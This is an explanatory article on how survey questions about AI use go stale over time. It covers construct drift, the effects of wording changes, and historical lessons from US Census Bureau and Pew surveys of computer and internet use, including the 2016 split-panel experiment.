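# Survey questions about AI use and how they go stale over time

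## What does it mean for a survey question to go stale?

Before ChatGPT was released, Eurostat's *ICT-ENT 2021*, the model questionnaire for that year's EU-wide business survey, included the question "Does your enterprise use any of the following Artificial Intelligence technologies?", with a yes or no for each of seven kinds. The Irish version of the form, the Central Statistics Office's *Survey on ICT Usage and E-commerce in Enterprises 2026*, still has the same question, with eight kinds.

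The share of EU firms that use AI rose from 7.7% in 2021 to 20% in 2025, according to The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies*. Many published figures on the spread of AI, like these, come from a survey question that statistical offices, polling companies and academics ask a sample every year or quarter (every two weeks for the US Census Bureau). They then publish the share who say yes. The 2025 round of the EU survey went to 157,000 firms, and officials use the EU figures to check progress towards the bloc's digital targets for 2030, as Eurostat (2025) explains in its notes on the data.

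A survey question goes stale when its wording stays the same but the answers no longer measure what readers of the results think they measure.

### Construct, validity and trend

Survey researchers call what a question is supposed to measure its construct. A glossary from the journal MIS Quarterly gives "age" as a simple construct and "user satisfaction" as a complicated one, with the warning that an instrument may not measure the construct it is said to measure.

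"Use of AI" needs a definition, even though it seems more like age than satisfaction because a firm either runs the software or does not. Kruasom (2026), in *Reflective, formative, hybrid, and composite measurement models in social science research*, lists treating a label as a definition among the frequent errors in measurement. Survey designers still have to decide which systems count, and whether one employee who tried a chatbot once makes the whole firm a user. They also have to choose a reference period, the stretch of time the question covers. Canada's statistical office asks firms about the past twelve months, while the EU question is about the present.

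A question is valid to the extent that its answers support the interpretation people give them. In *When the Target Domain Changes*, a paper on English-language tests, Gui (2026) stresses that validity belongs to a particular interpretation, for a particular population and use, and is not a permanent property of a test. This is also true of surveys. The 2021 list may have been a good measure of AI use in 2021 and could be a poor one now, even with the same wording.

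A trend is the series of figures produced by asking the same question repeatedly. Readers treat the difference between two points as a change in the world, which is valid only if the measure has stayed the same. *Drifting*, a section of Matthew Salganik's *Bit by Bit*, a textbook on social research with digital data, quotes the sociologist Otis Dudley Duncan's advice: "if you want to measure change, don't change the measure". A question about AI can come to measure something different even if its wording stays the same.

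### Why a reported figure moves

A change in the share of people or firms who report using AI may have any of six causes, and often has several at once.

- Behaviour changed. More people took up AI, or some gave it up. This is the change that everyone wants to read off the chart.
- The technology came to include new things. Eurostat's seven kinds in 2021 ran from text mining to self-driving vehicles, and the only one for generated content covered written and spoken language. A later EU regulation on EUR-Lex, the bloc's database of law, adds programming code to that entry and gives pictures, video and sound an entry of their own.
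- People's understanding of the word changed. A respondent's idea of what AI means can shift as the technology evolves and spreads, as Goldschlag, in *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI*, an essay for the US think tank Economic Innovation Group, points out. Someone who once thought of warehouse robots may now think only of chatbots, and leave the robots out.
- The question's scope or examples stopped covering common uses. After the 2006 US midterm elections, Pew Research Center's *Lessons learned from more than 20 years* recalls, its researchers sorted online news into newspaper websites, TV news websites, internet news sites such as Google News, and "other". The "other" group drew as many answers as any of the rest.
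- The wording changed, as when the US Census Bureau widened its question in November 2025 from AI in producing goods and services to AI in any business function, and the share of firms using it went from 10% to 17%.
- The sample or the mode of interview changed. Eurostat brought veterinary practices into its business survey in 2021, for instance, and a survey team may move from telephone to web. The person who answers for a firm matters too: some researchers think senior executives know more about their firm's AI than the junior employee who may end up with a government form, though Goldschlag notes that others disagree.

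Construct drift is a change over time in what a question measures, even though its wording stays the same. It happens when people come to understand the question differently, or when its scope no longer covers common uses. A change in behaviour is not drift, because the survey is meant to detect it. Changes to the wording, sample or mode can distort a trend just as badly, but the survey team makes them on a known date. They cause a series break rather than drift, meaning that later figures are not directly comparable with earlier ones.

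The arrival of new technology is harder to classify because the label "use of AI" could refer to either of two constructs. If the survey team meant "use of whatever counts as AI at the time", a firm that starts using an image generator has become an AI user, and the rise in reported use is genuine. If they meant the tools of 2021, a yes based on the image generator is drift.

The mix of software counted as AI in a survey can change from year to year. According to Statistics Canada's *Analysis on artificial intelligence use by businesses in Canada* (2026), the share of Canadian businesses using AI to produce goods or deliver services rose from 6.1% in 2024 to 12.2% in 2025 and 19.2% in 2026. That share includes any firm that uses at least one type of AI, and the mix of types changed between 2025 and 2026. Among firms that used AI, the share with AI-based decision-making systems rose from 5.7%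 to 13.7% and the share with large language models rose from 19.1% to 24.8%, while the share with AI marketing automation fell from 23.1% to 19.8%.

### The arithmetic of a wrong yes and a wrong no

A simple formula connects what a survey shows to what is true:

reported share = true share × chance that a user says yes + (1 − true share) × chance that a non-user says yes

The most common worry is that people who use AI will answer no because they do not recognise AI built into another product. In 2021 Eurostat explicitly counted AI built into purchased systems, and 53% of the EU firms that used AI had bought ready-to-use commercial software, according to Eurostat's *Use of artificial intelligence in enterprises* (2024). A manager who does not know that the software contains AI cannot report it. Non-users may also answer yes because they mistake ordinary software for AI.

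Suppose that between two surveys, true use rises from 20% to 30% and the chance that a user says yes falls from 0.9 to 0.6, while no non-user ever says yes. The first survey gives 0.20 × 0.9 = 18%, and the second gives 0.30 × 0.6 = 18%. The reported figure stays flat even though use has grown by half. At the old rate of recognition, the second survey would have given 27%.

The error can also go in the other direction. If true use stays at 20% and the chance that a user says yes stays at 0.9, but the chance that a non-user says yes rises from zero to 0.1, the reported share rises from 18% to 26%. While most people are non-users, a change in their rate of false yeses affects the reported share more than an equal change in the rate at which users say yes, because non-users outnumber users, by four to one at 20% true use.

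The formula also gives a rough test of how much of a real trend drift could explain. In the EU figures, suppose that nine in ten AI-using firms said yes in 2021 and no non-users did. True use would then have been about 8.6%. For the reported share to reach 20% in 2025 with no new users, about 13% of non-using firms would have had to say yes by mistake. That is hard to believe, so AI use among EU firms almost certainly grew. How much it grew is much less certain. Assuming no non-users said yes in 2025, the true share was 22% if nine in ten AI-using firms said yes, and 33% if only six in ten did. Even a very large sample could not determine the true share, because the survey provides one number and the formula has three unknowns.

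### The term and its older relatives

"Construct drift" is not an established term in survey research, but writers in neighbouring fields use it in different senses. Paz (2026), in *Technological Transitions and the Limits of Inference in Adaptive Educational Systems*, describes it as a gradual or abrupt change in the meaning of a construct over time, and credits the idea to work by Haertel from 2006. Gui uses it for the mismatch that arises when students start to read and write with AI assistance while English tests still measure what they can do unaided. *Psychometric applications of generative artificial intelligence* uses it for test items written by a language model that read well but stray from the intended construct, which is a serious problem when constructs are as closely related as depression and burnout.

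Older terms describe much of what it means for a question to go stale. Statistical offices use the term "comparability over time", which Eurostat rates as very good for some of its indicators, such as internet access, and satisfactory for others, such as e-commerce. Researchers who compare countries distinguish literal equivalence, where the wording is the same everywhere, from functional equivalence, where the wording may differ as long as the question measures the same thing in each place. This distinction also applies to one country surveyed in different years, because a question can keep the same wording for a decade while what it measures changes considerably.

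The nearest term in health research is response shift, which *Psychometric evaluation of the german version of the parent-adolescent communication scale* describes as a change over time in how a person evaluates a construct. For example, a patient may come to judge the same symptoms by a different standard. *Modeling repeated self-reported outcome data* (2021) tested for response shift in kidney patients on a transplant waiting list by looking for individual questions about depression whose answers moved differently from the underlying symptoms. It found no substantial shift, so the way people evaluate a construct does not always change with time and circumstances. Response shift concerns the same people over time, though, whereas a survey of AI use usually draws a new sample, and the standard may change for a whole population at once.

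In educational testing, item parameter drift is a change in how a test item functions from one occasion to the next. *Examining Item Parameter Drift as a Source of Construct Shift* applies the idea to differences between school grades at one time, so this term's meaning varies too. All of these problems threaten measurement invariance, the condition that questions relate to the underlying construct in the same way at different times or in different groups.

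### Comparability against relevance

Leaving a question's wording alone, as Duncan's maxim seems to recommend, is not enough to keep its results comparable over time, as political scientists found fairly early. Mockabee and Bishop (2011), in *Comparability of Measurement in Public Opinion Polls*, propose a "consistency corollary" that a question should mean the same thing to respondents the second time as the first. For example, a question about "big government" in Washington may not have meant the same thing in the 1960s as in the 1950s. They argue that such a change in meaning does as much damage as rewriting the question. The error is also systematic, so it does not cancel out across many respondents.

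Mockabee and Bishop wrote about political opinions, which can't be checked against anything outside the respondent's head. Someone could in principle check a firm's answer about AI use by looking at its software, but the survey team doesn't do this. It relies on the respondent to decide what the words "artificial intelligence" cover.

A survey team that keeps a question's wording can still compare answers across years, at least in the literal sense, but the question slowly becomes one about older AI. Updating the wording keeps the question relevant but gives up that direct comparison. Eurostat notes in one document that measuring technologies correctly requires adapting the questions, and that improved questions break time series. *Recent developments in the EU survey on ICT usage and e-commerce* (Kamińska, 2021) describes how Eurostat revises the questionnaire every year, partly because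 of policy needs and technology developments.

Drift is harder to see than the damage from rewriting a question, because it has no date. A rewrite causes a level shift, a jump in the figure at a known date that an analyst can mark on the chart. Paz makes the related point that a loss of invariance need not show up as noisy data or a badly fitting model, and can produce smooth trends that are easy to interpret but wrong. A long unbroken line may therefore deserve more suspicion than one with a gap, although most people read charts roughly the other way.

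Eurostat has kept the opening words of its AI question nearly the same while adding to the list of options beneath them. The question stays recognisable and can cover new tools. As a result, a firm whose only AI was an image generator would have found nothing to tick on the 2021 form but would count as an AI user on the 2026 Irish form.

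## What happened when surveys asked about computers and the internet?

Survey teams have had to adapt old questions to new technology before. The US Census Bureau first asked households about computers in 1984, and over the next thirty years it had to account for laptops, the internet, smartphones and tablets. Its staff and researchers at the Pew Research Center, a polling organisation, have published fairly frank accounts of how well their questions worked, including notes from test interviews and the results of one large experiment.

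### From modems to smartphones

The Census Bureau asks about computers in a supplement to the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey used to calculate the US unemployment rate. The supplement asked only about computers in 1984, 1989 and 1993, and added internet access in 1997, according to the Bureau's *About Computer and Internet Usage*. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency that works on communications policy, sponsors the supplement and dates its own series from 1994. According to NTIA, that year's questionnaire opened with "Does someone in this household own a personal computer?" It did not include the word "Internet". *Cognitive Pretesting of the 2015 CPS Computer and Internet Use Supplement* (Terry and Fobia, 2017) points out that the closest question asked whether households with computers had modems, which at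 the time connected computers to telephone lines.

In 1994 a modem was a fair sign that a household could go online, so the question was probably a decent one at the time. The word "modem" later stopped being useful, but a survey team that followed Duncan's advice strictly would still be asking about modems. *Cognitive Pretesting the 2011 Computer and Internet Use Supplement* (Nichols, Jurgenson and Drom, 2011) describes a woman who chose "cable modem service" from a list of connection types because she knew she had a modem, although DSL and dial-up connections use modems too.

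Nichols and her colleagues had interviewed 20 people in and around Washington in late 2010 and early 2011 to test the next edition of the supplement. Smartphones were already causing errors. Two people in the first round went online only by phone, and both answered "no" when asked whether anyone in the household used the internet from home. The testers moved the smartphone questions to the start, so that people would have phones in mind, and added an instruction to include mobile devices. Everyone in the second round answered correctly, but because of a recruiting oversight, none of them went online only by phone, so the testers never found out whether the changes worked for people who did.

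They also tried asking how much time people spent on the internet. Some people counted the hours they had spent reading a downloaded book offline, and the testers wondered whether someone whose phone buzzes with every new email is online 24 hours a day. NTIA dropped the questions about time spent on particular activities. Better wording might have helped a little, but "time on the internet" was a clear idea only when people had to sit down at a computer and connect.

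IPUMS's *Computer and Internet Use Sample Notes*, a guide for researchers who analyse the data, lists several changes between editions besides wording. In 2010 and 2012 the Bureau asked only about the household as a whole, so every member of a household has the same answer in the data. In 2013 it gave the questions to only part of the sample. A trend line through all these years therefore combines figures that the Bureau collected in different ways.

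### The fall in measured computer use in 2013

In July 2013, computer use as the supplement measured it fell for the first time since 1994. Terry and Fobia report that it fell most among Hispanic respondents.

A review of the questionnaire suggested that the wording about devices might be to blame. The Bureau had asked about desktops, laptops and tablets in a single yes-or-no question, which ended with some brands of tablet as examples. Ryan and Bauman (2017), in *Comparison of Data on Computer and Internet Use*, think some people may have focused on the brand names and said no because they owned none of them, even though they had another kind of computer. If so, the error came from an attempt to keep the question up to date. The 2011 testers had recommended adding tablets to a similar question, though several of the people they interviewed did not know what a tablet computer was.

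Morris (2015), in *Introducing NTIA Data Central*, suggests that the decline in home computer and internet use might also be seasonal, because the 2013 survey took place in July, when families are more likely to be on holiday, and the previous one took place in October. People were also moving to phones. The share who went online by mobile phone rose from 27.3% in July 2011 to 45.1% in July 2013, while the share who did so by desktop computer fell from 44.8% to 39.8%. Some of the fall in computer use may therefore have been real. The published accounts do not settle the cause of the decline, and it would be hard to settle now because the wording, the season, the sample and people's habits all changed at about the same time.

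For the July 2015 edition, NTIA and the Bureau wrote separate questions for desktops, laptops, tablets and e-book readers, mobile phones, wearable devices, and televisions or game systems that connect to the internet. If anyone in the household used a device, interviewers asked who. This shifted the survey's focus from households towards individuals, which made sense once members of the same household had their own phones and habits. NTIA's preview of the survey stresses that the new structure made it simpler to add devices while preserving the ability to track change. For example, the team could add a question about smart watches without changing the one about laptops.

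NTIA's first results showed internet use rising from 56% in 2013 to 66% in 2015 among children aged 3 to 14, and from 51% to 56% among people aged 65 or older. Among people aged 25 to 44 it stayed at 83%. The survey was redesigned between those years, so some of the increase could come from the new questions rather than from greater use. The unchanged figure for 25- to 44-year-olds is evidence against an effect across all ages, but that group had less room to rise, and questions that prompt a parent to name each user of each device could easily pick up children whom earlier editions missed.

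### How far back is "current" use?

Before the 2015 survey went out, the Bureau tested it in cognitive interviews, in which people explain how they understood a question and arrived at their answer. Between September and December 2014, two staff members interviewed 30 people in the Washington area, in two rounds of 15. They asked people to think aloud and, as a warm-up, had them count the windows in their home and describe what they pictured.

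The survey team wanted to know about current use, but the instructions didn't specify this. In the first round, interviewers asked 12 people how far back they were thinking when they answered questions about email and health-monitoring devices. Two were thinking of the past six months. The other ten went back a year or more, including one who went back 15 years, so a person who gave up email in 2005 could have been counted as using it in 2014.

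The testers recommended defining "current" as the past 30 days, according to Terry and Fobia (2015), an earlier version of the report. NTIA adopted the idea of a fixed period but chose six months. The new instructions told people to focus on devices that they had access to and had used "at least occasionally during the past six months". In the second round, all 12 people who answered the same follow-up question had kept to the six-month period.

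Ten of the twelve volunteers misread the question, which is too many to attribute to individual quirks and shows that the wording allowed the misreading. Twelve volunteers from one city are not enough to estimate how many Americans had misread it. Earlier editions probably had the same problem, so their figures for "use" don't cover a definite period. This matters more for things that many people stop using. Few people give up home internet access, so a one-year and a six-month period will give much the same answer. When many people try something once and abandon it, the longer period can count far more of them as users.

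The interviews also revealed smaller problems. One man said he used the internet while travelling because he had a stand-alone satellite navigation device, which doesn't need the internet. Another person counted online classes as using the internet "at school". Five of the eleven people asked about home internet service did not know what "data caps" were. The new questions, which asked about one device at a time, caused no trouble in either round.

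The Bureau had also hoped to learn why measured computer use dropped so much among Hispanic people in 2013. Hispanic participants understood the questions as well as everyone else, though they identified technical terms that would be hard to translate. The drop remains unexplained, since the interviewers tested the revised questions, not the 2013 ones.

A device's name can still confuse survey respondents decades after the device becomes common. When the Bureau tested the supplement again in 2023, the six-month period was still in place, but three of the first 16 people had trouble with the question about desktop computers. One counted a work laptop as a desktop because it never left the desk. Katz, Piccirillo and colleagues (2023) explain in *2023 NTIA Internet Use Survey Cognitive Testing Round 1* that the definition was also out of date. It described a desktop as too large or heavy to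 move often, and the testers changed it to a computer that must be plugged into a power outlet. They then asked the last four people about laptops before desktops, and none of the four confused the two.

### Pew's four definitions of an internet user

Pew has tracked internet use since the 1990s. It kept the label "internet user" throughout but changed which answers qualified someone as one. *Survey Questions* (Perrin and Duggan, 2015) lists four definitions.

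- Before January 2005, an internet user was anyone who said yes to a single question, which asked whether they ever went online, either for the web or for email.
- From January 2005 to February 2012, there were two questions, "Do you use the internet, at least occasionally?" and a matching one about email. A yes to either was enough.
- From April 2012 to April 2013, Pew added a third question, on whether people accessed the internet on a cell phone, tablet or other handheld device. A yes to any of the three was enough.
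- From April 2013, Pew merged the internet and email questions into one and kept the mobile question. A yes to either was enough.

The changes show that Pew's researchers thought some people who only used email, and later some who only used a phone, might not count that as using the internet. "At least occasionally" was also clearer than "ever", which could include somebody who had gone online once.

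An extra question of this kind can only raise the count. Everyone who qualified under the two-question definition in February 2012 would still have qualified two months later, and some others would have qualified through the mobile question. Pew asked the two old questions alongside the new one between April 2012 and April 2013, so an analyst can measure the difference by leaving out the mobile answers and recalculating the figure for the same people. The merger in April 2013 made this impossible, since nobody can separate a yes to "the internet or email" into its parts.

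Pew Research Center's questions about online news had to change in similar ways. In 1996 it asked people whether they got campaign news from "computer on-line sources", a phrase it now calls dated and clunky. Its researchers also wonder whether people who read the news in an app, without opening a browser, think of it as getting news "online".

### Estimates between 79% and 89%

By 2018 several large US surveys were measuring internet use in different ways. Pew Research Center's *Why survey estimates of the number of Americans online don't always agree* (2019) compares Pew's estimate with those from three federal surveys: the Current Population Survey, the National Health Interview Survey and the American Community Survey, the Census Bureau's large yearly household survey.

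| Survey | Who counts as online | Share of US adults |
|---|---|---|
| Pew telephone survey, January 2018 | People who use the internet or email at least occasionally, or go online on a mobile device | 89% |
| American Community Survey, 2017 | People in households with internet access, paid or free | 88% |
| Current Population Survey | People in households where someone uses the internet at home | 81% |
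| Current Population Survey | The same, plus households where someone goes online through a mobile data plan | 83% |
| Current Population Survey | The same, plus households where someone uses the internet anywhere else | 85% |
| Current Population Survey | People who personally use the internet, in any place | 79% |
| National Health Interview Survey, 2018 | People who say yes to "Do you use the internet?" | 79% |
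| National Health Interview Survey, 2018 | The same, plus people who send or receive email | 81% |

The gap between 79% and 85% in the Current Population Survey figures depends entirely on which answers the analyst adds together and whether they count a person or everyone in that person's household. All four figures come from the same interviews, so differences in sample or method cannot explain the gap.

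Comparisons between surveys are harder to interpret. Pew thinks wording and scope explain at least part of the gap between the 88% and the 81%. A household can have access that nobody uses, for example if internet service comes free with the building. Some people may also take "using the internet at home" to mean only a fixed connection, whereas the American Community Survey's answer options clearly include mobile devices. The 88% figure also counts everyone in a connected household as having access, and it leaves out people in dormitories, nursing homes and prisons, whom the Bureau did not ask.

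The eight-point gap between Pew's 89% and the health survey's 81% is harder to explain, since both figures cover people's own use and include email. Pew's mobile question is one likely cause. Another is that the federal surveys have high response rates, so Pew may have reached a somewhat different set of people.

Some internet users sincerely say that they do not use the internet, because they do not regard services like Facebook as part of it. In a study of 11 emerging and developing countries, Pew found that a median of 10% of adults used social media but said that they did not use the internet. In the formula from the previous section, these people lower the chance that a user says yes.

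Researchers can't use the Current Population Survey to measure how common this mistake is in the United States. Its interviewers ask about social media only if a person has already said they use the internet, so they never ask people who use social media but say they don't use the internet. Skipping questions that seem not to apply keeps the interview short, but it also prevents the survey from catching wrong answers to the first question. An AI survey would have the same problem if it asked about particular tools only after a person had said they use AI.

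### "Mobile broadband plan" and "cellular data plan"

The American Community Survey is much larger than the other surveys. In 2013, when it first included questions about computers and the internet, the Census Bureau sampled 3.5 million addresses and completed 2.2 million household interviews. By the time the first results came in, the Bureau had reason to think one of the answers was badly wrong.

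In the 2013 American Community Survey, 64% of households reported having a handheld device such as a smartphone, but only 33% reported a "mobile broadband" subscription. *2016 American Community Survey Content Test Evaluation Report* (Lewis and Barth, 2017) points out that, if both figures were right, around half of the households with such a device were using it without a data plan. The Current Population Survey offered the same answer option that year, and only 19% of households chose it. Yet the two surveys had nearly the same share of households with any internet subscription, at 74.4% and 74.2%. Ryan and Bauman suspected two causes for the gap in mobile broadband. The first was that the Current Population Survey relied more on telephone interviews, and households that answered by telephone were less likely to report mobile broadband. The second was that people did not understand the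 term. Some took it to mean wifi, and many found the word "broadband" confusing wherever it appeared. When people are this unsure of a term, small differences in how a question is asked may change their answers a lot.

The Bureau's testers had anticipated this problem. In 2011 Nichols and colleagues recommended replacing "mobile broadband plan" with "data plan", the term that phone companies used. Bureau staff kept the old text so that the supplement would stay consistent with the American Community Survey, for which they had already field-tested internet questions. The two surveys used the same words, but their figures still differed by 14 points.

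#### The experiment

Between February and June 2016 the Bureau tested revised questions on 70,000 home addresses, separate from the main survey. It drew the addresses in pairs from a list sorted by location, then randomly assigned one address in each pair to the existing questions and the other to the revised ones. The Bureau calls this a split-panel test, which is another name for a split-ballot experiment. Because both versions ran at the same time, a real increase in phone use would affect both groups equally.

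Households could answer online or by post. Interviewers phoned those that had not replied, then visited a sample of those that still had not. The response rate was 93.5% for both versions, and the two groups did not differ significantly in age, sex, education or home ownership. Any difference in answers too large to be due to chance therefore comes from the questionnaire.

| | Existing version | Revised version |
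|---|---|---|
| *Share of all households* | | |
| Pay for or subscribe to internet access | 82.3% | 83.8% |
| Desktop or laptop | 80.7% | 78.6% |
| Handheld computer (existing), smartphone or tablet (revised) | 79.8% | 82.4% |
| Some other computer | 7.9% | 4.6% |
| *Share of households with an internet subscription* | | |
| Mobile broadband plan (existing), cellular data plan (revised) | 39.7% | 79.9% |
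| Cable, fibre-optic or DSL | 85.0% | 81.4% |
| Satellite | 6.0% | 6.5% |

Reported use of mobile internet doubled. The answers on satellite and dial-up connections, where the Bureau had changed little, did not differ significantly.

The Bureau had also moved the option to the top of the list, where people were more likely to notice it. The question before it no longer asked about a "subscription" but about whether the household paid "a cell phone company or Internet service provider", which may have reminded people of their phone plans. The new term probably accounts for most of the 40 points, since many people in the test interviews had not understood the old one, but the experiment cannot separate its effect from those of the other changes.

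#### Checking whether people give the same answer twice

A higher figure is not necessarily a better one. To judge the quality of the answers, the Bureau telephoned households again at least two weeks later and put the same version of the questions to them, to the same person where possible. It then worked out two measures. One is the gross difference rate, the share of people whose answer changed:

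gross difference rate = (yes then no + no then yes) ÷ everyone who answered twice

The rate was 38.1% for "mobile broadband plan" and 17.4% for "cellular data plan". Few households would have bought or cancelled a data plan within a few weeks, and such households should be about equally common in both groups, so most of these changes are errors.

The other measure, the index of inconsistency, accounts for answers that would match by chance. It divides the gross difference rate by the rate expected if the second answer were unrelated to the first. With the old wording, people who answered the second time at random, with the same overall shares of yes and no, would have changed their answer about 50% of the time. The actual rate of 38.1% gives an index of 76.5%. With the new wording, the index was much lower, at 52.3%, but the Bureau regards anything over 50% as high inconsistency. Lewis and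 Barth add that the measures for mobile broadband are somewhat biased because they assume the same average error in both interviews, which the data did not support.

These checks catch people who change their answers, but not people who misunderstand the question the same way both times. To detect that kind of error, the Bureau needed an outside comparison. The nearest was the 2015 Current Population Survey supplement, which found mobile internet in 61% of households with a subscription. This supports the view that 40% was too low, but it is also well below 80%, a gap that Lewis and Barth leave to future research. Some households may have said yes to a "cellular data plan" when they only had an ordinary phone contract.

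#### The tablet category

The existing form had no separate option for tablets. It listed a desktop, laptop, netbook or notebook, a handheld computer or smart mobile phone, and "some other type of computer". The revised form dropped "netbook", "notebook" and "handheld", and listed smartphones and tablets as separate options.

Adding tablets changed the answers about other devices. The share of households with a desktop or laptop was about two points lower on the revised form, although the Bureau had expected it to stay the same. Lewis and Barth think that some people who owned a tablet but no desktop or laptop had been ticking the desktop or laptop box because no other box fit better. Others had ticked "some other type of computer" and written in "tablet", which would explain why the share for that category fell from 7.9% to 4.6%. Answers also became more consistent between interviews. On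 the existing form, 10.8% of people changed their answer about handheld devices in the second interview, compared with 7.0% for smartphones and tablets on the revised form.

So a missing category can inflate the figures for a related older technology. The old series would have overstated how many desktops and laptops were in American homes, and the error would have grown as tablets spread.

Simplifying the form also had a drawback. The existing version had separate options for cable, fibre-optic and DSL, which the revised version combined into one. The share of subscribing households reporting any of these was 85.0% on the existing version and 81.4% on the revised one. Lewis and Barth cannot tell whether people over-reported with three boxes or under-reported with one.

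#### A break in 2016

The Bureau put the revised wording into the main survey at the start of 2016, before it had the experiment's results, and used the experiment to check that decision. The main survey therefore had no parallel run, in which old and new versions go out side by side. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Comparing Computer and Internet Use Data from 2016 to Previous Years* advises caution with comparisons, since many of the changes "may be due to the revised wording and improved measurement". Someone who ignored the warning could easily conclude that mobile internet had spread rapidly in American homes within a year.

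The experiment gives a rough estimate of the level shift. That estimate cannot simply be subtracted from the trend, because the experiment's figures lack some of the adjustments the Bureau makes to the main survey, such as those for people who did not respond.

### Different levels, similar trends

The surveys gave different estimates of how many Americans were online, but they mostly showed the same trend. Pew Research Center found that internet access at home, use at home, personal use anywhere and its combined measure all rose, with similar changes from year to year. Ryan and Bauman report that the two Census Bureau surveys were 14 points apart on mobile broadband in 2013, but both showed it rising between 2010 and 2015.

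The formula from the previous section explains why this can happen. If the chance that a user says yes and the chance that a non-user says yes both stay the same from one survey to the next, then

change in reported share = change in true share × (chance that a user says yes − chance that a non-user says yes)

A poor question will therefore still show a rise in use if its faults stay constant and users are more likely than non-users to say yes, but it will understate the rise. If only half of the people with a mobile data plan recognised it as "mobile broadband", and nobody else said yes, a true increase of 20 percentage points would appear as 10.

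Survey faults have to stay constant for a trend to be reliable, and around 2013 they may have changed. Besides the fall in computer use, the Current Population Survey showed a slight decline in household internet use between 2012 and 2015, but Lewis and Barth note that this decline is not statistically significant and does not appear in other data. The internet grew enough over twenty years for the growth to show up in every series, but over two or three years, with growth slower and people moving from computers to phones, the change in the figures was small enough that a reworded question or a summer survey could reverse it.

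## What do people count as "using AI"?

A question like "Do you use AI?" leaves people to decide what "AI" is and what counts as "using" it. NatCen (2025), which runs the British Social Attitudes survey, says that there is no agreed definition of AI, and that people have interacted with AI directly since ChatGPT arrived at the end of 2022. Some people also know that they use AI but would rather not say so.

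### From robots to chatbots

Gallup tested how people understand the term "AI" when it prepared questions for its 2026 World Poll, which covers more than 140 countries. In November and December 2025, local interviewers held cognitive interviews with 48 people in Colombia, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom, including some who did not use AI. Lau and Nugroho write in *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI* that the interviewers first asked what AI meant, without giving hints. People mostly talked about chatbots, and often left out search tools, smart home devices and the software businesses use to make predictions. Some of the South Africans called AI "ChatGPT" even when they meant a different tool.

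Gallup also tried an abstract definition, that AI "enables computers or other devices to do things that usually require human thinking", but it confused people more than it helped them. The final definition lists common uses (writing text, creating images, audio and video, and answering questions) and names particular tools, with different examples for each country. This makes the question easier to understand but also narrower. Generative AI can do everything on the list, so someone whose only AI is a smart thermostat will probably say no. Gallup plans to compare the answers over time, but the names of today's tools could become as outdated as "modem".

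Interviews with 48 people cannot show how common each understanding is, and Gallup had no earlier interviews to compare them with. The best evidence of change comes from two surveys in German schools, reported by researchers at Goethe University Frankfurt in *Free word association analysis of students' perception of artificial intelligence* (2025). Pupils named three things they associated with the term "artificial intelligence". The first survey covered 526 pupils between September 2021 and January 2022, before ChatGPT, and the second covered 310 others in May and June 2023. The share who mentioned robots fell from 55% to 41%, and the share who mentioned computers fell from 25% to 18%. In the second survey, 39% mentioned ChatGPT. Words to do with the future, such as "progress", fell from 9.2% of all mentions to 4.6%. That fits an older finding in *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic*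 (2020), by Kelley, Moessner and colleagues, that "futuristic" was one of four main themes in how 10,005 people in eight countries felt about AI.

The second group of pupils was almost two years younger on average, so age may explain part of the difference. "Robot" was still the most common answer in 2023, and 24 of the 41 most common words showed no significant change. In earlier studies that the Frankfurt researchers cite, 25% and 37% of people mentioned robots, so the figure varied a lot between surveys even before ChatGPT.

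Two surveys of American adults from after ChatGPT's release are harder to compare. In August 2023 the polling company YouGov gave 1,000 people a list of ten technologies and asked which they thought of first when they thought of AI. Robotic automation systems came top with 20%, followed by text-generation tools with 13% and customer support chatbots with 10%. In February 2026 Pew asked 5,119 people to name, in their own words, the first type of AI that came to mind. About three in ten named chatbots and 8% named robots or science fiction (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *What do Americans think AI is?*). Some of that difference must come from the method, since a list with robots on it reminds people of robots. When YouGov let people answer in their own words, chatbots, robots and virtual assistants were the most common themes.

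"AI" still means different things to different people. For *What Do People Really Think About AI?*, Second Raven asked 500 US adults in October 2025 whether AI products have more benefits than drawbacks, then had an AI interviewer ask what they had been picturing. Most had pictured generative tools like ChatGPT. Others had pictured virtual assistants, search algorithms, fitness trackers or medical tools, and some had pictured a futuristic AI unlike anything they use now.

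### A flat line while chatbots spread

This change in meaning may have affected one of Pew's own trends. Since December 2022 Pew has asked: "Just your impression, how often do you interact with artificial intelligence (AI)?" The results in Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026) give these shares for people who answered "almost constantly" or "several times a day":

| Survey | At least several times a day |
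|---|---|
| December 2022 | 28% |
| February 2024 | 22% |
| August 2024 | 27% |
| June 2025 | 31% |
| February 2026 | 36% |

The figure was no higher in August 2024 than in December 2022, a few weeks after ChatGPT came out. Yet by August 2024 a third of US adults had used a chatbot. One explanation is that people in 2022 counted things like voice assistants and recommendations as AI, but by 2024 many thought of AI as chatbots and had stopped counting the rest. If so, construct drift hid some of the growth in AI use.

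The surrounding questions could also explain it, because they changed while the wording of the question about how often people interact with AI stayed the same. Before 2026, Pew's question about how much people had heard about AI began with a short definition, which gave recognising speech or pictures as examples. Pew lists no result for that question in February 2024, when the share was lowest, so people in that survey may not have seen the definition. In 2026 Pew dropped the definition. Immediately before asking how often people interacted with AI, it also asked them to name the first type of AI that came to mind. Somebody who has just typed "ChatGPT" may well count only chatbots.

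The answer options also don't include "never", so the 34% who in 2026 chose the lowest option, "less often", include both occasional users and people who do not use AI at all.

### Does a weather app count?

Between 26 November and 4 December 2024, Gallup surveyed nearly 4,000 US adults online with Telescope, an organisation that promotes responsible technology. When asked whether they had used an AI-enabled product in the past seven days, 36% said yes, 50% said no and 14% were not sure. Gallup then asked the same people about six kinds of product.

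| Used in the past week | Share of US adults |
|---|---|
| Weather forecasting apps or websites | 87% |
| Streaming services | 83% |
| Online shopping apps or websites | 82% |
| Social media | 81% |
| Navigation apps or websites | 81% |
| Virtual assistants, such as Siri or Alexa | 50% |
| At least one of the six | 99% |

Half of the people who said no to the first question used five or six of these products. Maese, in *Americans Use AI in Everyday Products Without Realizing It*, adds the 50% who said no to the 14% who were not sure and concludes that 64% of Americans use AI without realising it. These people resemble the social media users who told Pew that they did not use the internet.

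Whether they were wrong depends on the definition of AI. Gallup defined it as "computer systems able to perform tasks that normally require human intelligence". People once planned routes and predicted the weather themselves, so navigation and weather apps fit, and a pocket calculator arguably does too. A definition this broad isn't very useful for tracking adoption, because a figure that starts at 99% can rise by at most one point.

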